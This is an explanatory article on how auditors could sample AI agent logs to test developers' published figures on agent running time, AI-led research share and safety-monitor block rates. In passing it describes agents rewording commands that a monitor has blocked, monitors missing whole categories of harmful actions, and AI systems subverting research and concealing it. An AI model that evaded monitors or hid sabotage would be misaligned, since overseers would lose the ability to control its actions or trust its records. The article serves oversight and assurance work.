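# Statistical audit sampling of AI agent research logs

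## Agent logs, reported figures and the idea of an audit sample

Audit sampling means checking some of the records behind a figure to draw a conclusion about all of them. Financial auditors rely on it because a large company records far more transactions than anyone could inspect. Companies that develop artificial intelligence do much of their research with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by issuing commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. These companies now publish figures on how long the agents run, how much of the research they lead and how often a safety system stops them. The evidence for these figures is in millions or billions of computer records. An assurer (an independent person or firm that tests a reported figure and states a conclusion on it) could have people examine only a tiny part of them.

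### The published figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A workday is eight hours, so this is about 25 agent-hours per human workday, where an agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total hours of human labour.

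An assurer would have to test both numbers in this ratio. The running time comes from computer records, while the human workdays must come from another source, such as staff records. An error of 10% in either number changes the ratio by about 10%. OpenAI counts any member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. It also cautions that its metrics of coding-agent use cover "most, but not all, usage", because the tools change so quickly. Including the missing usage would probably raise the ratio somewhat above 3.1, though an outsider cannot tell by how much.

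Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed on 17 September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Its headline finding is that Claude "leads" 26% of the research and development work as of August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and Claude does none of it fully autonomously.

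Reports differ slightly on how low the figure was before it rose to 26%. Mint gives less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, gives 1% in March. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes of "effectively nothing at the start of the year". All three could be true, but an assurer who wanted to test the growth as well as the latest value would need the dated series from the company.

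In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks each action before it runs. Of the more than a billion decisions that the company analysed for the month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 actions. A second, offline monitor reviews the agents' work afterwards. Mint reports that this monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those reach a human.

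Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the offline monitor's flagging rate as one to two transcripts per 1,000. If the monitor flags 100,000 transcripts a week at that rate, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, or about 220 to 440 million in August. A billion decisions would then average between two and five per transcript. This is very few for a research agent, since fixing one fault in a program can easily take dozens of commands. The explanation may be innocent: a "transcript" may be a short fragment of a longer run, the two monitors may cover different sets of agents, or a "decision" may exclude routine steps. Anyone drawing a sample needs to know which explanation holds, because it determines what there is to sample.

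Anthropic's figures on computing power cover a single week, 13 to 20 July. In that week, about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. For AI-driven research alone, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because, The Business Times reports, it counted as capability work any computing power that served safety and capability equally. Because the company picked the week itself, there is no mathematical basis for extending the figures to the other 51 weeks of the year.

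### The scale behind the 26%

The meaning of "leads" here comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a proposal of 17 June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. (O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American occupations.) Epoch AI split the research work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The levels appear as AL0 to AL5 in press reports of Anthropic's index.

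| Level | Epoch AI's word for it | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for a lookup, for brainstorming or for polishing a text; the way people work stays the same |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person still makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
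| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

AI-led work is therefore work at AL4. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run has become slow. If the agent investigates, writes a fix and tests it, and the researcher steers once and approves the outcome, the task is AL4. If the researcher reads each result and picks the next experiment, the task is AL3, even though the agent may have written all the code in both cases.

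The 26% headline figure depends heavily on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. More than 90% of Anthropic's work was rated AL3 or above, with 26% at AL4 and none at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3. If a tenth of that AL3 work were rated AL4 instead, the headline figure would rise to more than 32%. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and invites others to develop better rating methods. Anthropic had Claude do the rating, and Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of standard methods.

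The 26% is a share of measured research work, not of agents' running time or sessions. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records of July 2026, including messages on Slack (a workplace chat service), and grouped them into 542 task nodes, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI used a different part of Epoch AI's proposal, the six categories, to sort its agents' tokens (the small units of text that a language model reads and writes) by the type of work they served. The 3.1 and the 26% measure different quantities, so neither can be used to check the other.

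A simpler, hypothetical case helps show the arithmetic of sampling. A developer reports 10 million agent sessions and 5 million agent-hours for one quarter, with 26% of sessions led by AI. A session is one continuous run of an agent on a request, including all the actions it takes. The average session therefore lasts half an hour, and 2.6 million sessions are labeled "led by AI". The 26% is deliberately similar to Anthropic's number, but it is a share of sessions, which makes it much easier to test.

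### What an agent log contains

An agent log is the record that software keeps while an agent works. Formats vary, but any log that could support reported figures needs much the same contents. It identifies the session, the model, and the person or program that made the request, and it gives the session's start and end times. It also lists each step in order, with the text the model wrote, the command it issued (such as running a program, changing a file or starting another agent) and the result. If a monitor checks the agent's actions before they reach the computer, the log should also include its verdict on each one.

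Those entries record events. Other entries are opinions about events that a person or system adds later, such as that AI led the session or that the session succeeded. For its success rates, for example, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines sessions and judges how they turned out, and left out sessions whose outcome remained uncertain. Errors take a different form in each kind of entry. An assurer can test a duration by comparing two clock times, but has to read the session and form a view to test a label.

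At one minute each, the billion decisions that Anthropic analysed for August would take a person 16.7 million hours to read, or about 8,300 person-years of 2,000 hours. That is one month at one company, and keeping up would need about 100,000 people reading full time. One minute is an optimistic estimate for many decisions, because whether a command was harmless can depend on what the agent did an hour earlier. The invented developer's records would take less time to read, but at ten minutes a session, its 10 million sessions would still need more than 800 person-years a quarter. One person could read 300 of those sessions in 50 hours.

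### What auditors mean by a sample

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies and sets their rules for audit sampling. Its standard *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying an audit procedure to fewer than all of the items in an account balance or class of transactions to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. Auditors in many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing 530, whose definition is similar and requires that every sampling unit have a chance of selection. A sampling unit is the item the auditor draws, which for an agent log could be an action, a session, a task or an agent-hour.

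Unlike a spot check, an audit sample is meant to evaluate the whole population, which is all the records about which the assurer wants to draw a conclusion. An engineer who opens twenty interesting sessions learns only about those twenty, while an assurer who selects sessions at random from the complete list can infer something about the ones left unread. For a large population, the strength of that inference depends on the number of sessions in the sample and hardly at all on the fraction of the log they make up, so a sample of a few hundred can support a conclusion about 10 million.

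Auditors use projection to estimate the error in a population from the error in a sample. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 among the 50. Multiplying by twenty gives a projected overstatement of $60,000. Suppose an assurer draws every 20,000th session from the invented developer's log, 500 sessions in all, and finds that their recorded durations exceed the true ones by five hours in total. The projected overstatement is 5 × 20,000 = 100,000 agent-hours, or 2% of the reported 5 million.

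AS 2315 does not cover AI logs, and its examples deal with receivables, payables and disbursements. Its reasoning still applies to AI logs because very little of it depends on money. But an auditor who doubts a recorded debt can write to the customer and ask. When an agent has run on a developer's own computers, there is often no outside party to ask, and the log that the assurer tests comes from the company whose figure is in question.

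Auditors use samples for two purposes, and both apply to the reported AI figures. In a test of details, they check whether a recorded amount, such as 5 million agent-hours, is right. In a test of controls, they check whether a safeguard, such as an online monitor that should stop dangerous actions, worked as prescribed. But the PCAOB notes that sampling generally does not apply to controls that leave no documentary evidence of their operation. Anthropic's claim that 100% of its agents' actions pass through the online monitor raises a related difficulty, since an action that bypassed the monitor might well have left no log entry to sample. An assurer would learn more about that claim by studying how the system routes commands.

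An auditor should individually examine any item for which sampling risk is not justified, such as one so large that an error in it alone could make the account wrong. The roughly 50 transcripts a week that Anthropic's monitoring escalates to people would be candidates. They total about 650 a quarter, so an assurer could read them all and sample only from the rest.

### Two ways to reach a wrong conclusion

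Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a check of every record. It falls as the sample grows. Non-sampling risk is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason: the assurer chose a procedure that could not have revealed the error, or looked straight at the error and failed to recognise it. One of the PCAOB's examples is an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts in a company's books. However many customers reply, the procedure cannot reveal debts that the company never entered. (An amendment to AS 2315 takes effect on 15 December 2026. It alters only the paragraph on non-sampling risk and leaves the definition of sampling and the rules for planning a sample alone.)

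The PCAOB holds that good planning, supervision and professional practice can reduce non-sampling risk to a negligible level. That is plausible when the test is whether an invoice carries an approval, but much less plausible when the test is whether an agent led a piece of research. If two careful reviewers disagree about where AL3 ends and AL4 begins, raising the sample from 300 sessions to 3,000 will reduce sampling error but will not resolve their disagreement. For labels of this kind, non-sampling risk is likely to be larger than sampling risk.

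An audit sample is useful even when software can read the whole log, because the sample can test the software. At Anthropic, software already reads much of the log. Checking every record removes sampling risk from the software's results, but an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement, as AS 2315 notes, and so can a monitor. If a monitor doesn't recognise some type of harmful command, it will miss every instance, and the published rate of blocked actions won't reflect the misses. To learn how often the monitor is wrong, a person has to judge a random sample of its verdicts by other means.

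Sampling risk takes two forms. Suppose the invented developer reports 26%, but a careful review of all 10 million sessions would give 35%. If the sample happens to contain few of the wrongly labelled sessions, the assurer may accept the wrong figure, which the PCAOB calls incorrect acceptance. If the 26% is sound but the sample happens to contain unusually many wrong labels, the assurer may reject a good figure, which the PCAOB calls incorrect rejection. The PCAOB does not treat the two as equally serious. After an incorrect rejection, the auditor does more work, which ordinarily leads to the right conclusion, so the main loss is time. An incorrect acceptance may leave a misstatement undetected.

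The AI-led share is awkward to audit because a developer could have a motive to misstate it in either direction. A developer that wants to impress investors gains from a high number, and one that faces calls to slow down may prefer a low one. The two errors call for different samples. An auditor can find wrongly applied labels by sampling sessions labelled "led by AI", but can find missing labels only by sampling the invented developer's remaining 7.4 million sessions. Auditors face the same problem with accounts payable. Sampling the recorded debts will not show that a company left some out, so they may instead sample later payments and look for purchases that the company should have recorded earlier.

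### How much error to accept

Any large log contains some mistakes, so the assurer has to decide beforehand how many would matter. For amounts, the PCAOB calls this limit tolerable misstatement, which is the largest error in an account that would not, combined with errors elsewhere, make the financial statements materially wrong. For controls, the limit is a tolerable rate. In an agent log, a deviation is a sampled record that fails a predefined test, for example because its label is wrong. The tolerable deviation rate is the highest error rate at which the assurer would still accept the reported figure.

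The projected error then has to stay well below the limit. In the PCAOB's example, an account of $1 million has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. A projection of $10,000 from an appropriate sample can leave the auditor reasonably assured, but a projection close to $50,000 may not, because the true error could easily be larger than the projection. At the same rate of 5%, the invented developer's 5 million agent-hours would have a tolerable error of 250,000. The projection of 100,000 agent-hours is under that limit, but whether it is far enough under depends on how much the projection would vary from one sample of 500 sessions to another.

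The sample size also depends on the error rate the assurer expects to find. If experience suggests that about 1% of labels are wrong and the tolerable rate is 5%, a fairly small sample is enough to distinguish the two. If the expected rate is 4%, the assurer needs a much larger sample. If the sample contains more errors than the plan assumed, the assurer has to revisit the plan and any other tests that relied on the same assumption.

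Financial auditors have customary figures to start from. For a test of controls, the PCAOB suggests that a tolerable rate of 5% or less might be reasonable if the auditor wants a high degree of assurance from the sample, and 10% or more if the auditor also relies on other tests. Applying these rates to agent logs without thought would be a mistake, because Anthropic's online monitor blocked about 0.002% of decisions, and 5% is more than 2,000 times that. A sample that showed only that fewer than 5% of the allowed actions should have been blocked would give the public almost no information about the monitor.

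The AI-led share has no customary tolerable error, and the limit should depend on what people use the figure for. A regulator who wants to know whether the share has passed 20% can accept an error of several percentage points in a reported 26%. If the threshold were 25%, an error of little more than one point could reverse the answer. The assurer, not the developer, should set the limit before anyone opens a sampled record.

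Assurers need to consider the cause of errors as well as their number. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider the nature and cause of each misstatement, and whether it arose from carelessness, misunderstanding or fraud. In a sample of agent sessions, one label that someone altered on purpose would deserve more attention than ten accidental errors. Those ten errors might be unrelated, or they might all come from one faulty rule in the labelling software, in which case the assurer can look for every other session that the rule affected.

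### Statistical samples and levels of assurance

Auditors may choose between statistical and non-statistical sampling. In statistical sampling, they select items at random and use probability theory to evaluate the result, which lets them calculate the sampling risk. In non-statistical sampling, they judge that risk without calculating it. The PCAOB accepts both approaches, and it accepts either random or haphazard selection (picking items without any conscious pattern) as a way to obtain a representative sample. It says that non-statistical sampling, properly done, ordinarily needs a sample of comparable size or larger.

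The case for statistical sampling is strong for agent logs. The records are already electronic, so drawing a random sample takes almost no effort, whereas a person scrolling through millions of sessions will tend to stop at the vivid ones. More important, governments and the public are supposed to rely on the reported figures, and they would have to take a non-statistical conclusion more or less on trust. With a statistical sample, the assurer can publish how many records were drawn and how many failed, and anyone can recompute the upper limit, which is the highest error rate consistent with the sample at the chosen confidence level.

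How much an assurer claims also depends on the type of engagement. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and it supports a positive statement that the figure is fairly stated in all material respects. Limited assurance takes less work, and the assurer says only that nothing came to light to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage. An assurer could test the invented developer's labels with a sample at 95% confidence and still be able to offer only limited assurance on the 26%, for instance because it had no good way to establish that the log was complete.

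All of this requires access, and developers have started taking steps to provide it. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, give them access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor metrics such as the ones it published. However, there seems to be no published case yet of an assurer drawing a formal audit sample from a developer's internal agent logs.

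The closest related work is probably *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had extensive access and could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. As a result, outsiders can read the conclusions but cannot follow most of the steps that led to them.

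This would be less of a problem for an audit sample, because its result consists of a few numbers, and a competitor would learn very little from the fact that 4 labels out of 300 were wrong. But an audit sample would also address a narrower question. METR set out to judge how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one plausible interpretation. A sample of sessions can show whether a reported share agrees with the records behind it, but not whether research goes any faster as a result. OpenAI similarly cautions that some of its own indicators are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how they relate to progress.

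## Defining the records to be sampled and what counts as an error

Before drawing a sample to check the statement that AI leads 26% of a company's research, an assurer has to turn it into a claim about individual records, because no single session can confirm or contradict the overall figure. This means deciding which records the statement covers, over what period, what the 26% is a percentage of, and what a reviewer would have to find in a record to count that record as an error.

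Suppose the invented developer's three figures (10 million sessions, 5 million agent-hours and 26% of sessions led by AI) cover only agents doing research in the quarter from July to September, and a program labels each session on Epoch AI's scale after it ends. Two people could still count the same log honestly and get quite different results.

### Four kinds of claim

Developers publish four kinds of figures: totals, shares, rates and claims of full coverage. Each kind needs its own population and its own sampling frame, the list from which the assurer draws the sample. This list may omit part of the population. For labels, the assurer also needs a reference label, the classification it treats as correct after careful review.

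| Claim | Population | Sampling frame | Sampling unit | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total: 5 million agent-hours (invented developer) | All research sessions that ran during the quarter | List of sessions with start and end times | Session | The recorded duration is wrong, or the session does not belong in the total |
| Share: AI led 26% of sessions (invented developer) | All research sessions of the quarter, whatever their label | List of sessions with their labels | Session | The label differs from the reference label |
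| Rate: the monitor blocked one decision in 47,000 (Anthropic) | All the monitor's decisions in August | The monitor's own records | Decision | The monitor allowed a harmful action or blocked a harmless one |
| Full coverage: 100% of actions pass through the monitor (Anthropic) | All actions that the agents carried out | A separate record of executed commands | Executed action | The monitor gave no verdict before the action ran |

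Software can check a total without sampling by adding up all 10 million durations. The sample tests whether the durations themselves are accurate, which depends on what counts as running time. If an agent starts a training job at six in the evening and reads the result at eight the next morning, its session lasts 14 hours, though the model may have worked for only ten minutes. If 100,000 of the invented developer's sessions were like this, they would make up 1% of its sessions but 1.4 million of its 5 million agent-hours. Whether those hours are errors depends on the developer's definition, so the assurer needs it in writing before opening any records.

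When a claim is about a share, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose that 260,000 of the invented developer's 2.6 million "led by AI" labels are wrong, and that the program also missed 260,000 AI-led sessions among the other 7.4 million. Then 5.2% of all labels are wrong, but the true share is still exactly 26%. An assurer who rejected the figure because the deviation rate exceeded 5% would be rejecting a correct number. The assurer therefore has to record the direction of each wrong label and decide whether the claim under test is the share itself or the reliability of the labels.

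A rate of blocked actions can also be read as two claims. The first is that the monitor issued about 21,000 blocks in more than a billion decisions, which a computer can recount in full. The second, which most readers will probably take from the figure, is that agents seldom try anything dangerous. The second claim depends on whether the monitor's verdicts were right and on what counts as one attempt. If an agent rewords a blocked command four times and is blocked each time, the monitor records five blocks. If every agent did that, the 21,000 blocks would represent only 4,200 separate attempts.

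One deviation disproves a claim of full coverage, but a sample without deviations can't prove it, because the assurer may not have drawn the few actions that went unmonitored. The sampling frame also has to come from a source other than the monitor's records, which contain only actions that reached the monitor. Because the monitor is supposed to check actions before they run, an action that ran even a second before its verdict would also be a deviation. The population may be narrower than "100%" suggests, since Business Today ties the claim to agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, which would exclude agents on any other platform.

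Some published claims do not fit any of the four kinds. For example, METR estimates that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. The estimate is not a tally of records that are each right or wrong, so an audit sample could test some of its inputs but not the estimate itself.

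### How the unit changes the share

In eight of ten hypothetical sessions, a researcher directs the agent closely. Each of these sessions lasts half an hour and uses 50,000 tokens. The agent leads the other two, which each last three hours and use 800,000 tokens. The two long sessions belong to the same task, while each short session is a separate task.

| Unit | Led by AI | All | Share led by AI |
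|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 | 9 | 11% |
| Sessions | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Agent-hours | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Tokens | 1.6 million | 2 million | 80% |

All four percentages are correct. The invented developer's 26% could change just as much. If its AI-led sessions averaged one hour, they would account for 2.6 million of its 5 million agent-hours, or 52%, and the remaining sessions would average about 19 minutes.

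The unit also determines which errors matter. If a person led one of the two long sessions labeled as AI-led, the AI-led share falls from 20% to 10% of sessions and from 80% to 40% of tokens. If AI led one of the short sessions labeled as person-led, its share rises from 20% to 30% of sessions but only from 80% to 82.5% of tokens. An assurer testing a share of tokens should therefore put most of the effort into long sessions.

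Actual use seems to be at least as uneven as in this example. OpenAI reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of tokens a day, while the user at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. If an assurer sampled people at random, about half of them would be at or below the median, whereas a random sample of tokens would come mostly from heavy users. OpenAI values the tokens at the prices it charges outside customers, so a price cut would lower the dollar figures even if researchers used their agents just as much.

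The best unit depends on what the reader wants to know. Tasks or sessions are better for measuring how often researchers hand work to an agent, and agent-hours are better for measuring how much agent activity people have to supervise. Tokens are closer to computing cost. A developer should choose the unit before seeing the quarter's results and use the same one each quarter. Otherwise it could report whichever percentage looked best, and an assurer could still truthfully confirm the number.

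### Why work is harder to sample than tokens

Research work has no natural unit like the token. Software logs every token a model reads or writes and adds them up to an exact total, but "make the training run faster" could count as one task or twelve, and a researcher may do part of it by thinking on the walk home.

Epoch AI's task list has six categories that follow the research cycle: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing results, and communicating them. Each category has subcategories. "Run", for example, includes monitoring training runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. Epoch AI suggests that companies could classify their internal usage logs by activity, such as "writing experiment code" or "deciding what experiment to run next".

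When OpenAI sorted its coding agents' tokens into the six categories, the largest category in January was code for research and infrastructure. That category has grown since, as have technical help and run monitoring. High-level planning is still a very small fraction of the tokens.

An assurer could check a classification like this by sampling stretches of tokens and comparing OpenAI's category for each with a reference label. A whole session would be a poor sampling unit because an agent might analyse a failed experiment, repair the code, start a new run and write a summary in one session. Even if every token were classified correctly, the share of tokens in each category would be a weak guide to the work agents do. An agent can decide in two sentences whether a month-long project continues and then write thousands of lines of routine code, so a small share of tokens for planning does not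 show that agents have little influence on plans.

Anthropic's 26% is a share of research work, so the agent log is not its population. Mint reports that the company instead worked from Slack and other internal documentation. These sources can include work that people did without AI, which leaves no trace in an agent log but belongs in the denominator. Leaving that work out would have raised Anthropic's figure only modestly, to less than 29%, even if all the work below the "collaborates" level (less than 10% of the measured work) had involved no AI.

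A workplace chat is a poor sampling frame because a task that five people argued about might appear five times, and one that an engineer finished quietly might not appear at all. A message may also show that someone solved a problem but not how much of the solution came from an agent. To find the reference label for one task, an assurer might have to match the message with an agent session and a code change, and perhaps talk to the researcher.

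The share of work led by AI also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a company has two groups of tasks: 90 that involve fixing failed tests, all led by AI, and 10 that involve choosing which experiment to scale up, all led by people. AI leads 90% of the work if every task counts equally and 50% if each group does. If the ten choices took people more time than the 90 repairs, weighting by human hours would put AI's share below 50%. An assurer could not test Anthropic's 26% figure without knowing the weighting rule behind it.

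Redrawing the list of tasks can have the same effect. Epoch AI split a task when it thought AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. This is sensible for tracking automation, but it changes the count. A task at the "collaborates" level might split into two parts that AI leads and one that a person still mostly does. The number of tasks AI leads then rises from none out of one to two out of three, although nobody is working differently. Epoch AI expects to add tasks and make the categories overlap less, so a company that reports a trend would have to apply one version of the list to every month.

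### Which metrics an agent log could support

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Agent logs could help support six of these metrics, but all six also need other records.

| Metric | Other records needed | What the agent log could show |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Monitor alerts, incident reports | What the agent did, and in what context |
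| Distribution of computing power | Job records of the computing clusters | What internal agents used their part for |
| Defects in AI-generated outputs | Code reviews, bug reports, later corrections | Which parts an agent produced |
| List of actions that AI may take without approval | Written policies, access settings | Whether agents kept to the list |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Survey of the people who decided | Which analyses and drafts AI supplied |
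| How researchers spend their time | Time-tracking software | When they instructed or corrected an agent |

The other eight need different evidence. Five are experiments: tests of AI on research tasks, comparisons of AI with people and mixed teams, trials of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage, tests for misaligned behaviour, and measurements of how much less computing power a given level of performance requires. These experiments produce logs, but the logs record tests rather than the company's daily research. The remaining three are staff surveys on productivity, the headcount and performance of researchers, and computing costs as a share of all research spending. A financial auditor could test the last from the company's accounts using familiar methods.

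Chan and colleagues' metric on defects is the closest to an audit sample. They suggest that companies examine randomly selected code changes, analyses of experiments and records of how someone monitored a training run. For each item, the company would note whether a person reviewed it, what was wrong with it and when the defect was found. Defects are fairly clear in code, which either works or doesn't. For a scientific paper, reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a defect, and some defects emerge only years later.

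An agent log would be especially useful for checking the list of permitted actions. A company might report that agents cannot change production code without approval, but Chan and colleagues warn that people may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought. An assurer could sample changes to production code and look for an approval before each one. A missing approval would be a clear deviation. An approval two seconds after a request to change 3,000 lines would satisfy the written rule, but the assurer would have to decide in advance whether to count it as a deviation.

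The count of subversion incidents is harder to test, even though the agent log may contain most of the evidence. The company's list includes only the incidents it detected, and an AI system that subverts research may also try to hide the subversion. An assurer who samples from the list can check whether the incidents happened as described, but cannot learn how many are missing.

### Period boundaries, duplicates and subagents

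Some errors come from the way a developer counts its records. Financial auditors check for transactions booked in the wrong period, and the same error can occur with agent sessions that cross the end of a quarter. The invented developer's 5 million agent-hours over 92 days mean that about 2,260 agents are running at any moment, on average. About that many sessions would therefore cross midnight on 30 September, which is only about 0.02% of the total. The error would matter more if some agents ran for weeks. If 500 agents started on 16 September and ran for 30 days, they would use 360,000 agent-hours, half of them after the quarter had ended. Assigning all of those hours to the quarter in which the agents started would add 180,000 hours to it, or 3.6% of the reported total.

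Duplicates arise when software saves a record, receives no confirmation and saves it again. An assurer is very unlikely to find them by reading a sample. If 100,000 of the 10 million sessions each appeared twice in the list, the chance that a random sample of 500 would contain both copies of any session is about one in 4,000. The assurer should therefore have software compare the identifiers and times of all 10 million records before drawing the sample.

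Restarts are harder to count. When an agent crashes after three hours and resumes from its last saved state, the log may show one session or two. AI-led sessions may well be longer than the rest, which would give them more time to crash. Suppose that 600,000 of the invented developer's 2.6 million AI-led sessions were really continuations of earlier ones. Merging them leaves 2 million AI-led sessions out of 9.4 million, and the share falls from 26% to about 21%. The published figure would therefore be well off even if every label were correct.

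Subagents, agents that another agent starts, can have an even larger effect. If an agent runs for two hours and starts five subagents that run for one hour each, the log contains one session of two hours if subagents are not counted, or six sessions totalling seven hours if they are. OpenAI says that its figures on how many agents researchers run at once include subagents, but it does not explicitly say so for its ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to one human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cites another site, MLQ, for the claim that the 3.1 includes them. If it does, and if subagents made up half of the running time (an illustrative guess), the ratio without them would be about 1.5.

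Subagent sessions can also be mislabeled. A researcher may direct the main agent step by step, which puts the work at "collaborates". But the five subagents take their instructions from the main agent, so a program that checks each session separately might find no human involvement and label all five as led by AI, or even as autonomous. Five of the six sessions would then count as AI-led, even though a person made every decision.

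For the invented developer, these are the counting rules:

- A session belongs to the quarter in which it starts, but only the hours that fall inside the quarter count towards the 5 million.
- Waiting time counts while an agent waits for a computing job, and stops counting while it waits for a person.
- A restart on the same request continues the original session.
- A subagent's run is a separate session with a link to its parent, and it takes the parent's label.

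Under the first rule, the two populations differ slightly. A session that started late on 30 June and ran into July contributes hours to the quarter's total but does not belong among the quarter's 10 million sessions. Including it among them is a deviation, even if its duration and label are correct.

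## Attribute sampling: how often records are wrong

In attribute sampling, an assurer asks a yes-or-no question about each sampled record and uses the answers to bound or estimate how often the answer is yes in the whole log. For the invented developer, the question could be whether a session's label differs from the reference label. The usual steps come from *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The auditor defines the deviation and the population, sets the sample size, draws and examines the records, and works out what the result implies for the unexamined records.

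### Three numbers to set before the draw

A deviation should be defined as a departure from a specific rule. In one AICPA example, a company requires a "Paid" stamp on every paid invoice, so a paid invoice without the stamp is a deviation. "Lack of effective cancellation of supporting documents" is too broad a definition, because the company never required stamps on the other documents. The auditor may also set a lower requirement than the company does. If purchase orders need four approvals and the auditor thinks one is enough, an order with only one need not count as a deviation. The auditor has less freedom when the rule itself is the published claim. If a developer tells the public that two people approve every change to production code, a change with only one approval is a deviation, even if the assurer thinks one is enough.

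The first step is to set the tolerable deviation rate. As an illustration, AICPA gives 2% to 7% for a control on which the auditor relies substantially, and 11% to 20% for one that matters little. Auditors can accept such rates because a payment without a recorded approval may still be correct. A wrong label on a session, by contrast, directly affects the published share.

The second number is the deviation rate the assurer expects to find, perhaps based on last quarter's test or a small pilot sample. It must be lower than the tolerable rate, or there is little point in drawing the sample.

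The third is the confidence level, which is the complement of sampling risk. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk has 95% confidence (AICPA, *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, a chapter from the guide's 2017 edition). The risk here is the chance of passing a log whose deviation rate is at the tolerable limit. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) note in *The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence* that auditing standards generally refer to "low" or "acceptable" risk without fixing a threshold, and that 5% is a common rule of thumb. A PCAOB footnote mentions 5% to 10% for tests of controls.

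### How many records a clean sample needs

If 5% of labels are wrong, the chance that one randomly drawn label is right is 95%. The chance that two are both right is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance that all *n* are right is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to 4.8% at 59 labels. An assurer who checks 59 randomly drawn labels and finds none wrong can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of all the labels are wrong.

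For a tolerable rate *p* and a confidence level *C*, the assurer needs a sample large enough that (1 − *p*)^*n* is no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

and the assurer rounds the result up to a whole record.

| Tolerable rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
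| 1 in 47,000 | about 108,000 | about 141,000 | about 216,000 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% adds about half to the sample, whereas making the tolerable rate ten times lower makes the sample ten times larger. At ten minutes a session, reading 2,995 sessions would take about 500 hours.

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's online monitor blocked decisions in August. To show that such a monitor allows harmful actions less often than it blocks actions, an assurer would have to judge 141,000 allowed decisions and find none harmful. At one minute each, that would take about 2,350 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person.

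Auditors use the same formula to try to catch at least one example of something serious, which they call discovery sampling. The AICPA treats it as essentially attribute sampling with an expected rate of zero. If someone had deliberately altered 1,000 of the invented developer's 10 million labels, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of containing one of them. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 sessions.

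### What it costs to allow no errors

A log passes a sample of 59 only if every sampled label is right, so many logs that are well within the limit also fail. If 1% of a log's labels are wrong, the assurer would reject this acceptable log 45% of the time, because the chance of at least one wrong label among 59 is 1 − 0.99^59.

The remedy is a larger sample that allows a few deviations. The sample sizes below are from the AICPA, for 95% confidence and a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. The percentages, calculated from the binomial formula, are the chances of rejecting the log at three acceptable true deviation rates.

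| Records (deviations allowed) | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 (none) | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| 93 (one) | 8% | 24% | 56% |
| 181 (four) | 0.2% | 4% | 30% |

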